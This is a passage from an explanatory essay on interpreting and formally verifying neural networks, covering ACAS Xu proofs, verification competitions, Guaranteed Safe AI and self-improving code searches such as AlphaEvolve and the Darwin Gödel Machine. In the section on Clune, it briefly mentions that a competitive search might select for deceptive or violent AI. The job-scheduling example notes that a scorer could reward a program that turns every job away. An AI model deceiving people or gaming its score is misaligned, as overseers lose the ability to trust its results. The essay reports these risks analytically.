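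They then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, which took just over 3,000 hours of processor time on advanced AI chips. The model did six kinds of task in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, such as turning a sentence into the passive voice. In all 25 layers, the researchers replaced its vectors for the variable part of the input with vectors from their equations. The model's accuracy barely changed, and the largest gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

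They could also edit the vectors. For the sum $-2+3\times(-4)$, they subtracted the part of the equation for 3 in its position and added the part for 8. The model then answered −34 instead of −14. Edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time, and the average over 31 types was 90.3 percent. In other edits, they moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. They could usually change a word by editing only the vectors for that word. Changing its position also required editing the vectors for many other words, because information about structure is spread out among them. Thompson's evolved circuit was hard to take apart for a similar reason, but here the researchers had an equation for how the information was spread.

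This is strong evidence against the view that nothing orderly can be found inside a large network. Gyges predicts that the best-optimized systems will have no explanation shorter than themselves, but part of GPT-OSS has one, at least for these tasks. The equation is less compact than it looks because $W$ is large. If each word and role had a vector of only 50 numbers, the product of a word vector and a role vector would have 2,500. $W$ would need 4 million numbers to turn that product into a vector of 1,600 numbers, the smallest size in the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues studied.

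The equation also describes only how the model stores its input. To predict what a model will do, people need to know the steps that follow, and here the original network still works out the answer using its own weights. The researchers don't explain how the network builds the vectors either. They had to propose the roles themselves, which they could do because they chose tasks whose structure people already know. Nobody could list the roles for the considerations that go into a piece of medical advice.

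### From a trained network to a Python program

For very small networks, a program can recover those steps automatically. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe a system called MIPS that trains a network and then converts it into ordinary code. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory $h$:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

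Here $x_i$ is the new item and $y_i$ is the output. The functions $f$ and $g$ are small networks, and MIPS has to determine what they compute.

It first looks for the smallest network that gets every test right. Then it rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the outputs unchanged. Next it examines the values of the network's memory, $h$. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded values of $h$ fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of the current digit of the answer and the carry. In other networks, the memory holds whole numbers that have been scaled and shifted. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are 1, 2, 4 and 5 multiplied by 1.5, plus 0.2.

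Once the memory consists of digits or whole numbers, MIPS can write out $f$ and $g$ as tables and search for the shortest formulas that fit them. For binary addition, with digits $s$ and $t$ and carry $c$, it found

$$\text{digit} = c\oplus s\oplus t, \qquad \text{new carry} = 1 \text{ if } c+s+t>1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of two digits is 1. It's the method people use on paper, and the one that Miller's group recognized in their evolved adding circuits.

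Michaud and colleagues then proved that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones far longer than those in the tests. They wrote the proof by hand in the verification language Dafny. It covers only the extracted program. The network might still make mistakes on long inputs, but the program can replace it. Training found the parts, and people could afterwards say what each was for, so a grown system doesn't have to stay unreadable if someone can analyze it this way.

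Simplifying the weights first can make the extracted program much easier to understand. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS produced a clean program with five variables, each holding one earlier number. Without this step, it produced a program that did the same job but used starting values such as 198 and 483 and repeatedly mixed its five variables together. Both programs were short pieces of Python, but hardly anyone could have worked out what the second one was for.

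MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples, solved 30 of the 62 but failed 13 that MIPS solved. The researchers left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on nearly half of the tasks for which a perfect network was available. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo also needs some care because it is now a very old model.

Some failures came from noise. A person could see the rule in the table, but a few wrong entries made the search for an exact formula fail. Others came from networks that don't count in whole numbers. When the task was to say which digit had appeared most often so far, the network kept track with a continuous quantity, which MIPS could not express.

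There is also a problem of size. If the memory holds $b$ binary digits, it has $2^b$ clusters, and MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to digits. The number of ways is

$$(2^b)!$$

That is 24 for two digits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. This growth may explain why MIPS could find the rule for whether the last two or three digits contain an odd number of ones, but not the last four. A cleverer search would help, and the researchers list other improvements, such as extending the method to the transformers behind chatbots.

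I doubt that these improvements would be enough for a language model. MIPS turns a network that is always right into a program that is always right. No network always predicts the next word of a text correctly, because writers could have continued in many ways. So there may be no exact program to extract, only a very large number of tendencies. People wrote down a great many such tendencies for Cyc, each with a reason, and still had no idea how many were missing.

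### Does the hand-written code do the work?

Gary Marcus, who worked with Lenat on the proposal to combine Cyc with language models, thinks the written part of today's systems deserves more of the credit. In 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to a file of 3,167 lines at its centre. Much of the file is a large set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 deep. He argues that Anthropic needed reliable behaviour and couldn't get it from a network alone, so it turned to classical AI. He thinks this vindicates the hybrids of networks and symbolic rules that he has recommended for 25 years, and says Claude Code is better because it is a hybrid, not because of its scale.

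The number of rules in a program doesn't show how much they contribute. Measuring that would require removing them and seeing how much worse the system performs. Barbaste and colleagues' rough comparison of harnesses comes closest to this test. The smallest harness scored in the same range as much larger ones, which suggests that the extra rules add little. Nobody has got a harness to repair software without a trained model inside it.

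Marcus's definition of a hybrid is also very broad, since almost any useful network runs inside a program with if-then rules. One reader commented under his post that OpenAI was already checking GPT-3's output for forbidden content by simple text matching. Lenat and Marcus proposed a much more specific hybrid in 2023, in which Cyc's rules would supply knowledge about the world and check the model's reasoning against it. The rules in a harness mostly manage the model, and don't supply everyday facts such as that parents love their children.

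His case is stronger for the tools that a harness connects to. When an agent runs its code, a compiler and tests show exactly what went wrong, and the agents that wrote proved software could hardly have done so without a proof checker. Stockfish is an even better example for him, because its hand-written search adds much strength to its trained evaluation. In each case, the written part does something that people can specify exactly.

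Written code around a model can also guarantee some things that the model can't. If every request to delete a file has to pass through a rule that blocks anything outside one folder, the rule holds whatever the weights are. But such a rule would be hard to check if it were spread across 486 branches. If each branch could go either way independently of the others, there would be $2^{486}$ combinations, or about $10^{146}$. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess". It would be easier to prove that an agent never deletes the wrong file if the rule were in a few separate lines that every request had to go through.

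## A collision-avoidance network: what can be proved about a trained system

People can prove some facts about a trained network without finding out how it works. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this for a set of small networks that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. They proved that the advice is sensible in several kinds of encounter and found an encounter in which it isn't.

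### From a table to 45 networks

The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Engineers first built ACAS Xu as a table of scores for the possible advisories. A computer calculated the scores from the engineers' mathematical description of encounters between aircraft, balancing the risk of collision against needless alerts. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that this was too large for existing aircraft electronics, so engineers trained networks to reproduce the scores. In simulations, the networks did as well as the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes replacing the networks with a compact series of yes-or-no questions.

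The prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

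Each network has about 13,000 weights and 300 ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but faulty advice could still occur in encounters that nobody simulated. Katz and colleagues wrote ten exact properties and checked them with a program called Reluplex. One property concerns a head-on encounter, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

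$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad -0.06\le\theta\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance to the intruder, $\theta$ its direction and $\psi$ its heading relative to the drone's. Whenever the inputs lie in these ranges, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The results for all ten properties were:

| Property | Result | Hours |
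|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 |
| Head-on intruder: never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| Slower intruder directly ahead, moving away: never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
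| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Out of time on 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | Refuted for 1 | 11 |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| Far-away intruder after "strong left": "clear" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

The 35 refutations in the second row came from a problem with the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later judged this acceptable. The refutation for "weak left" revealed a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

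None of these proofs shows that the aircraft will miss each other. In the head-on property, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by at least 1,900 feet every second, so they would meet in less than a second unless they were at different heights. A strong turn changes course by only 3 degrees a second, which would hardly help in that time. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that following the advice prevents collisions.

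### A proof about two units

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how such a proof works. Suppose the input $x$ lies between −1 and 2, and

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x-1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

We want to prove that the output $y$ never exceeds 1. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes its sum along unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the network is just a linear formula, so we can go through the cases:

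| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $-1\le x\le 0$ | $0$ |
| on | off | $0\le x\le 1$ | $x$ |
| on | on | $1\le x\le 2$ | $x-(x-1)=1$ |
| off | on | none | – |

The output is at most 1 in every case, which completes the proof. But each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

Working out the range of each unit separately takes much less computation. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between $0-1=-1$ and $2-0=2$. These bounds are correct but loose, since $y$ stays between 0 and 1. The upper bound of 2 combines $h_1=2$, which requires $x=2$, with $h_2=0$, which requires $x\le1$, and no input meets both conditions. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that such bounds are still useful because they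 contain every output the network can produce. If the bounds satisfy a property, the network does too. If they don't, the network may or may not satisfy it.

We can tighten the bounds by writing them as formulas in $x$. Between −1 and 2, $h_1$ is never above the straight line $\tfrac23(x+1)$, and $h_2$ is never below $\alpha(x-1)$ for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The best choice is $\alpha=\tfrac23$, which gives

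$$y\le\tfrac23(x+1)-\tfrac23(x-1)=\tfrac43$$

This is better than 2 but still above 1. So we split the problem according to whether the second unit is on. If it's off, $x$ is at most 1 and so is $y$. If it's on, the first unit must be on too, and $y$ is exactly 1. We need two cases instead of four. The best current tools alternate between bounding and splitting, a method called branch and bound.

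Reluplex instead searches for an input that breaks the property. It starts from a guess in which some units' outputs may not match their inputs, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that unit on and one with it off. Splitting on about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

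### What current tools can handle

Researchers have held an annual competition for these tools since 2020. Each problem gives the tool a network, a property and a time limit for proving the property or finding an input that violates it. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

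In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes each. One of them, PyRAT, proved the property in the table's first row for all 45 networks, in less than three seconds each. Reluplex needed 2.7 hours on average and failed on four of the networks. The property about strong turns, on which Reluplex ran out of time, is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. This assumes that the published results list the properties in their usual order, which fits the pattern of answers. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

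α,β-CROWN's results on other problems show the range of sizes and properties:

| Network | Weights | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences | 4,000 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice suits the encounter | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to the picture | 123 proved, 77 undecided |
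| Database and video-streaming tools | 33,000–37 million | Errors stay within limits, or larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 proved |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Label survives small changes to the picture | 18 proved |

The image classifier has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, but the properties are much narrower. They are examples of local robustness, which means that if $x$ is a particular picture and $x'$ is any picture close to it, the network gives both the same label:

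$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty\le\delta\;\Rightarrow\;\text{label}(x')=\text{label}(x)$$

The condition on the left allows each number in the picture to change by at most $\delta$. When the changes are this small, most units can't switch between on and off. In the two-unit example, if $x$ stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, the first unit would always be on and the second always off, leaving only one case to check. So the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. Transformers are also harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because they contain more complicated operations.

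Language models are far too large for these methods. Even GPT-OSS-20b has about 145 times as many weights as the image classifier. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights, to check whether its next token stays the same when the input vectors change very slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the check succeeded for 20 of 50 samples. Replacing one word with another would normally change the vectors far more than that. The result also isn't a strict proof, because it relies on a safety multiplier that the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 after the smaller one gave some wrong answers.

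A language model also feeds each token it writes back into its input, and loose bounds can grow very quickly in a network that does this. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports a test in which the range of outputs computed at each time step became the range of inputs for the next. For three-layer networks, the bounds stayed usable for 33 steps. For eight-layer networks, the median size of the range passed a million after 11 steps and reached $2.9\times10^{37}$ after 30. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tools for large networks therefore usually give up completeness, meaning that their proofs are reliable but they often can't decide whether a property holds.

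### Who checks the checker?

The verification tools belong to the trusted base, and some make mistakes. Katz and colleagues warned that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so its results aren't strictly guaranteed. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that the organizers counted as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

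A refutation is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample and see whether the property fails. A claimed proof is harder to check, and the organizers normally accept one unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties of the small vision transformers, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT may have a better method, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The people who set the transformer problems had removed those with easily found counterexamples, and they warned that the rest might not expose a faulty tool.

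One set of problems avoids this difficulty because its networks are built from 3-SAT problems with known answers, so the organizers know in advance which properties hold. Eventually, the organizers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as seL4's developers did.

### Does understanding a network shorten the proof?

The tools so far treat all weights alike and use no explanation of what the network does. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether an explanation helps. They trained small single-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a list and proved lower limits on how often the networks are right.

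Without any understanding, a proof has to run the network on every list. For four numbers from 0 to 63, that is

$$64^4\approx16.8\text{ million lists}$$

Suppose someone has worked out that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They can then check that each number gets more attention than any smaller one, using only 2,016 comparisons. To complete the proof, they must also check the copying and put an upper bound on how much the other numbers in the list can interfere.

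Gross and colleagues found that more understanding gave shorter proofs and that a more faithful explanation gave a better guaranteed accuracy, so the quality of the proof can be used to test the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier takes the weights and an explanation and returns the worst performance consistent with both. It cites later uses of the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

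The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the small differences have no pattern. In practice they may mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push the answer the same way. Over many layers, these allowances can add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The researchers suggest estimating typical behaviour instead, which might work for larger networks but would no longer rule out rare failures.

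### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue from Rice's theorem that nobody can verify an AI. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single method can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

An example shows why. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever deletes a file. We could take any program that deletes nothing and add an instruction at the end to delete a file. The new program would delete a file only if the original finished. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether the original program finishes, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program.

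The theorem is about a method that works for all programs, whether written or grown. It doesn't rule out proving a property of one particular program, as the seL4 team did. A fixed network is an especially simple case because it performs the same limited number of steps for every input and then stops. If it has finitely many possible inputs, people could in principle test them all.

In practice there are far too many inputs to check one by one. If each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network is a 32-bit number, there are $2^{160}$ possible combinations, and checking a billion per second would take about $5\times10^{31}$ years. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. The obstacle to verifying a network is the amount of work, which a proof that covers many inputs at once can greatly reduce.

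Written code often has a structure that makes such proofs possible. To prove that a loop adds up a list correctly, a programmer shows that the running total is right at the start and stays right at each step. The proof then covers lists of any length. The seL4 team's invariants work the same way. But written code has this advantage only if its programmers organized it around reasons that hold in general. People can also write a tangle of special cases that is very hard to prove anything about.

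Small networks have an advantage over written code because they have no loops or pointers. A tool can therefore prove a property of ACAS Xu automatically, whereas people had to find seL4's invariants themselves. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In the 2026 competition, one image classifier trained this way labelled 83.5 percent of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0 percent, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN proved that small changes to the picture would not alter it. A wider version labelled 85.4 percent correctly, but the proofs covered only 60.3 percent, partly because the tool ran out of time on one picture in seven.

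### Nobody has a formula for "harmless"

Engineers could write properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Even so, one of their ten properties forbade behaviour that they later accepted. They can't write down which arrangements of pixels show a cat, which is why so much of this research is about local robustness, which requires only that nearly identical pictures get the same label. A network can meet that requirement and still be wrong, for example by labelling every picture a cat.

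The filter for sentences is a small attempt to specify something about language. One of its tasks is to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A trained network, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers shortened to 30. They made variations of each sentence by changing letters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. The specification requires the filter to give the same answer everywhere in the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all these variations.

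The box may leave out phrasings that nobody generated, and it contains many points that don't correspond to any sentence. So some of the 662 refutations may involve inputs that no user could type. The specification also depends on two other grown systems, Sentence-BERT and Vicuna, which nobody has verified.

"Harmless" is harder still, because whether an answer is harmless depends on who is asking and what they are likely to do next, as well as on the question and the answer. A pharmacist and a poisoner might ask about a lethal dose in the same words. A formula based only on the text has to give the same result for both, so it will either block an answer to the pharmacist or allow one to the poisoner. As with spam, a hand-written program would face the same problem.

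### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes dealing with consequences explicitly by adding three parts to the AI. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model needn't describe everything, but it has to cover all effects that matter to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should if possible allow for more outcomes than can happen.

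This lets people use a grown system without understanding its weights. A large network could generate a plan or a small control program, which people would use only if it passed the verifier's checks. Agarwal and colleagues' data stores fit this pattern, with a simple world model in which messages can arrive in any order.

Researchers have also tried the idea on small physical systems. Suppose a controller $\pi$ chooses an action in each state $x$, and the world model $f$ gives the next state. A trained network marks out a set of states $S$, and the verifier has to prove that

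$$x\in S\Rightarrow x\text{ is safe},\qquad x\in S\Rightarrow f(x,\pi(x))\in S$$

If both hold, a system that starts in $S$ stays safe forever in the model. The verifier needs to consider only one step, so its bounds don't grow over time as they did in the 30-step test. The set $S$ serves as an invariant, like those in seL4, except that it was learned in training. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, with states of two to six numbers and at most a few thousand weights. α,β-CROWN proved six of them and refuted the other six.

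The most serious objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. In another set of problems, about the stability of a small drone, the world model is itself a network trained to approximate how the drone moves. The proofs concern that approximation and may not hold for the real drone. Similarly, suppose a verifier shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong in some important way. Then all we know is that

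$$P(\text{harm})\le 0.000001+0.01$$

which is about 1 percent. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the model, and further proofs about the AI can't reduce it. The proposal allows for several world models at once, but that helps only if at least one of them is accurate enough.

Allowing for more outcomes makes the guarantee safer but can make it useless. If a self-driving car had to assume that any oncoming driver might swerve at any moment, it could never use a two-lane road. To rule out most swerves, someone has to describe how people drive, and that description will sometimes be wrong.

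Most of what a general intelligence would do also still lacks a specification. Engineers can state that a reactor must stay below a certain temperature, and a verifier could check a proposed control program against that limit. But a chatbot's advice affects the world only through what readers do with it, so a world model would have to predict their decisions. The proposal is therefore most promising for software and for machines with well-understood physics, and its working examples so far are small.

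## Programs that search for better AI programs

Training finds a network's weights, but people still choose the network's layout, the rule that adjusts the weights and the material the network learns from. In 2019, Clune proposed automating all three with a program he called an AI-generating algorithm. This is the most ambitious version of the case for growing an AGI, because people would write only the search.

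### What Clune wanted to automate

Researchers had already automated some of the search for network layouts, which Clune called architectures, so he spent little time on it. His second target was the learning rule. In one of his group's experiments, a search produced networks in which some units turn learning on in one part of the network and off in the rest. This helps a network learn a new skill without overwriting an old one. A later version learned 600 tasks in a row.

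Clune's third target was the training environment, which he thought would be the hardest. He used an example from Stanley and Lehman to explain why it doesn't work to simply give every candidate an intelligence test and keep the best scorers. If someone gave IQ tests to bacteria, they would all score zero, so selection couldn't favor any of them. Thompson's crude first score for his tone circuit failed for much the same reason.

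Clune wanted a program that keeps inventing new tasks, each slightly beyond what its current learners can do. His group's first attempt, POET, trained simulated robots to cross obstacle courses. The program copied a course that a robot could already cross and changed it slightly, for example by widening a gap. It kept the new course only if it was neither too hard nor too easy for the existing robots. The robot that did best on the new course then trained there. Sometimes a robot got stuck on its course, and a robot from another course that did better there replaced it. But POET could vary only hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could never have produced a robot that opens doors or plays chess.

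Besides citing the historical trend away from hand design, Clune argued that a small team could start on his approach immediately, whereas assembling an AGI from separately invented parts might take an effort like the Apollo programme. He also expected that a slow, wasteful search could produce a quick learner, since evolution took an enormous number of trials to produce people, who can learn from a few examples.

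He conceded that the search might need orders of magnitude more computation than anyone had in 2019. He also expected the manual path to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term, and so far it has, since people designed the networks behind today's language models.

Clune also considered his own proposal more dangerous than the manual path. A researcher might add the last missing ingredient, leave the search running overnight and find out only afterwards that it had worked. If candidates had to compete to survive, the search might favour deception or violence. It might also cause suffering, if simulated creatures can feel. The result would probably be a very large black box, though he noted that ordinary networks might become so hard to read that the difference wouldn't matter. He published the idea because he thought that people would pursue it anyway if it was the fastest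 route, and that society should have time to prepare.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

In 2025 Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind made progress on the second of these targets with a program that discovered a rule for how game-playing networks learn from reward. Many such networks, or agents, played a large collection of games. A separate network determined how each agent should change its predictions and choices after playing, and an outer loop adjusted that network so that the agents earned more reward. The resulting rule beat every existing one on 57 Atari video games. It also beat several leading rules on games not used to discover it.

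People can explain every part of the formula that adjusts the weights in Stern's spam filter. Oh and colleagues' rule consists of trained weights, so researchers can use it without being able to say why it makes a particular change. If people used such a rule to train an AGI, they would have grown both the AGI and its training method.

### One cycle of a search through source code

Other recent programs search for source code instead of weights. A toy problem shows how they work. Suppose each machine in a data centre has 10 units of memory, and jobs arrive one at a time. Each job goes to the machine with the highest priority among those with enough free memory. If no machine has room, the centre starts another one. The search may change only the line that calculates the priority, and a person supplies the first version:

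`priority = free_memory`

This program sends each job to the emptiest machine. The scorer runs it on two lists of jobs and counts the machines used. The jobs in the first list need 4, 7, 6 and 3 units. The 4 and the 7 need separate machines, the 6 fits only beside the 4, and the 3 fits only beside the 7, so the program uses two machines. The second list has the same jobs in the order 4, 7, 3, 6. This time the 3 goes beside the 4, which leaves 3 units free on each machine, so the 6 needs a third machine. The total for both lists is five.

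The search prompts a language model with the problem, the line and its score to write a better line. Suppose the new line doubles the priority. This leaves the machines in the same order, so the score is still five and the search discards the change. The next line adds a minus sign, which sends each job to the fullest machine that has room. On the second list, the 3 now goes with the 7, which leaves room for the 6 beside the 4. The score falls to four, so the search keeps this line and starts the next cycle from it.

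| Line | First list | Second list | Score | Jobs of 5, 6, 3, 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `free_memory` | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| `2 * free_memory` | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| `-free_memory` | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Four is the best possible score because each list adds up to 20 units. But on the list in the last column, the winning line needs one more machine than the line it replaced. The scorer never uses that list, so running the search longer cannot reveal this. If the program could also turn jobs away, a scorer that only counts machines would give a perfect score of zero to a program that turned away every job.

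### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a large-scale system of this kind, in May. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and a scorer. Language models propose changes, and the system runs and scores the new programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs that rank near the top join the collection from which the system picks programs to modify next. The ranking also rewards variety, for instance in code length, to keep the collection from filling with copies of one early success.

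*Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known algorithms on about 75 percent of a set of problems and beat them on 20 percent. Google also used it on a real version of the toy problem, assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. Google Cloud says the rule it found recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* describes the rule as simple code that engineers can easily read and debug.

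AlphaEvolve also found ways to divide up large matrix multiplications that made them 23 percent faster on average than rules designed by experts. This shortened the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses, by 1 percent. If $s$ is the share of training time that this operation took before, then

$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.01,\qquad s\approx0.05$$

Even if AlphaEvolve had made the operation instantaneous, training time would have fallen by only about 5 percent. A search that improves one part of AI development at a time is soon limited by the parts it hasn't improved.

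Such projects still require a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They no longer had to write the algorithm, but they had to work out their goal in enough detail for a machine to score solutions against it.

Later systems have taken on harder parts of AI development. ASI-ARCH, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposes new network architectures, codes them and tests them. According to AI Central's *Self-Improvement*, it ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 hours of processor time and found 105 architectures that gave the best results of their type under controlled conditions. ASI-ARCH belongs to Clune's first line of research, but it also chooses where to search.

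TTT-Discover, from January 2026, keeps training its language model while it works on a problem. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that TTT-Discover made a key calculation in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, run over 15 percent faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the task found that it used a strategy similar to that of the best people but executed it better.

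### An agent that edits its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will make it better at its goal. Nobody has built a practical one, because such proofs are hardly ever possible. For example, a new testing tool that should help a coding agent may instead confuse the language model that uses it.

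Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), with Clune as one of the senior researchers, replaced the proof with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They began with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each cycle, the system picks an agent from its archive, preferring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

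The system ran for 80 cycles on SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software, which took about two weeks. It also ran on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The researchers tried the best agents with other language models too, and exchanged them between the tests:

| Test and language model | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
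| The same agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| The same agents with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent found on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent found on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The weights of the language models never changed, so these gains came entirely from the code around the models. The gains support Marcus's praise of harnesses more strongly than Barbaste and colleagues' comparison did, though the first agent was deliberately basic and the models are now old. A coding agent wrote the improvements, which included viewing a file by line number instead of all at once, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

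Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so better agents never improved themselves or others, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, and one bad change made further progress harder. The full system could go back to older agents. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored lower than their parents. A search that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

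The best agents performed about as well as good open-source agents that people designed, but worse than the best commercial ones. People wrote the part of the system that keeps the archive and chooses parents, and the agents couldn't change it.

Researchers have since tried to improve the search itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent that scores 40 percent may be a better parent than one that scores 45 percent if its changes make later improvements easier.

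The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself, which isn't true of an agent that gets better at writing poetry. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this limitation. A hyperagent contains a program for the task and a program for making improvements, and it can rewrite both. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems of this type have improved in several fields. The people who designed the search also control less of it in these systems.

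### Can people read what these searches find?

In the earlier examples, search and training mostly produced things that are hard to read, such as weights or chip settings. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine produce ordinary source code, which engineers can inspect, test and sometimes prove correct. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, Google's chip designers checked that the circuit would still work before accepting the change.

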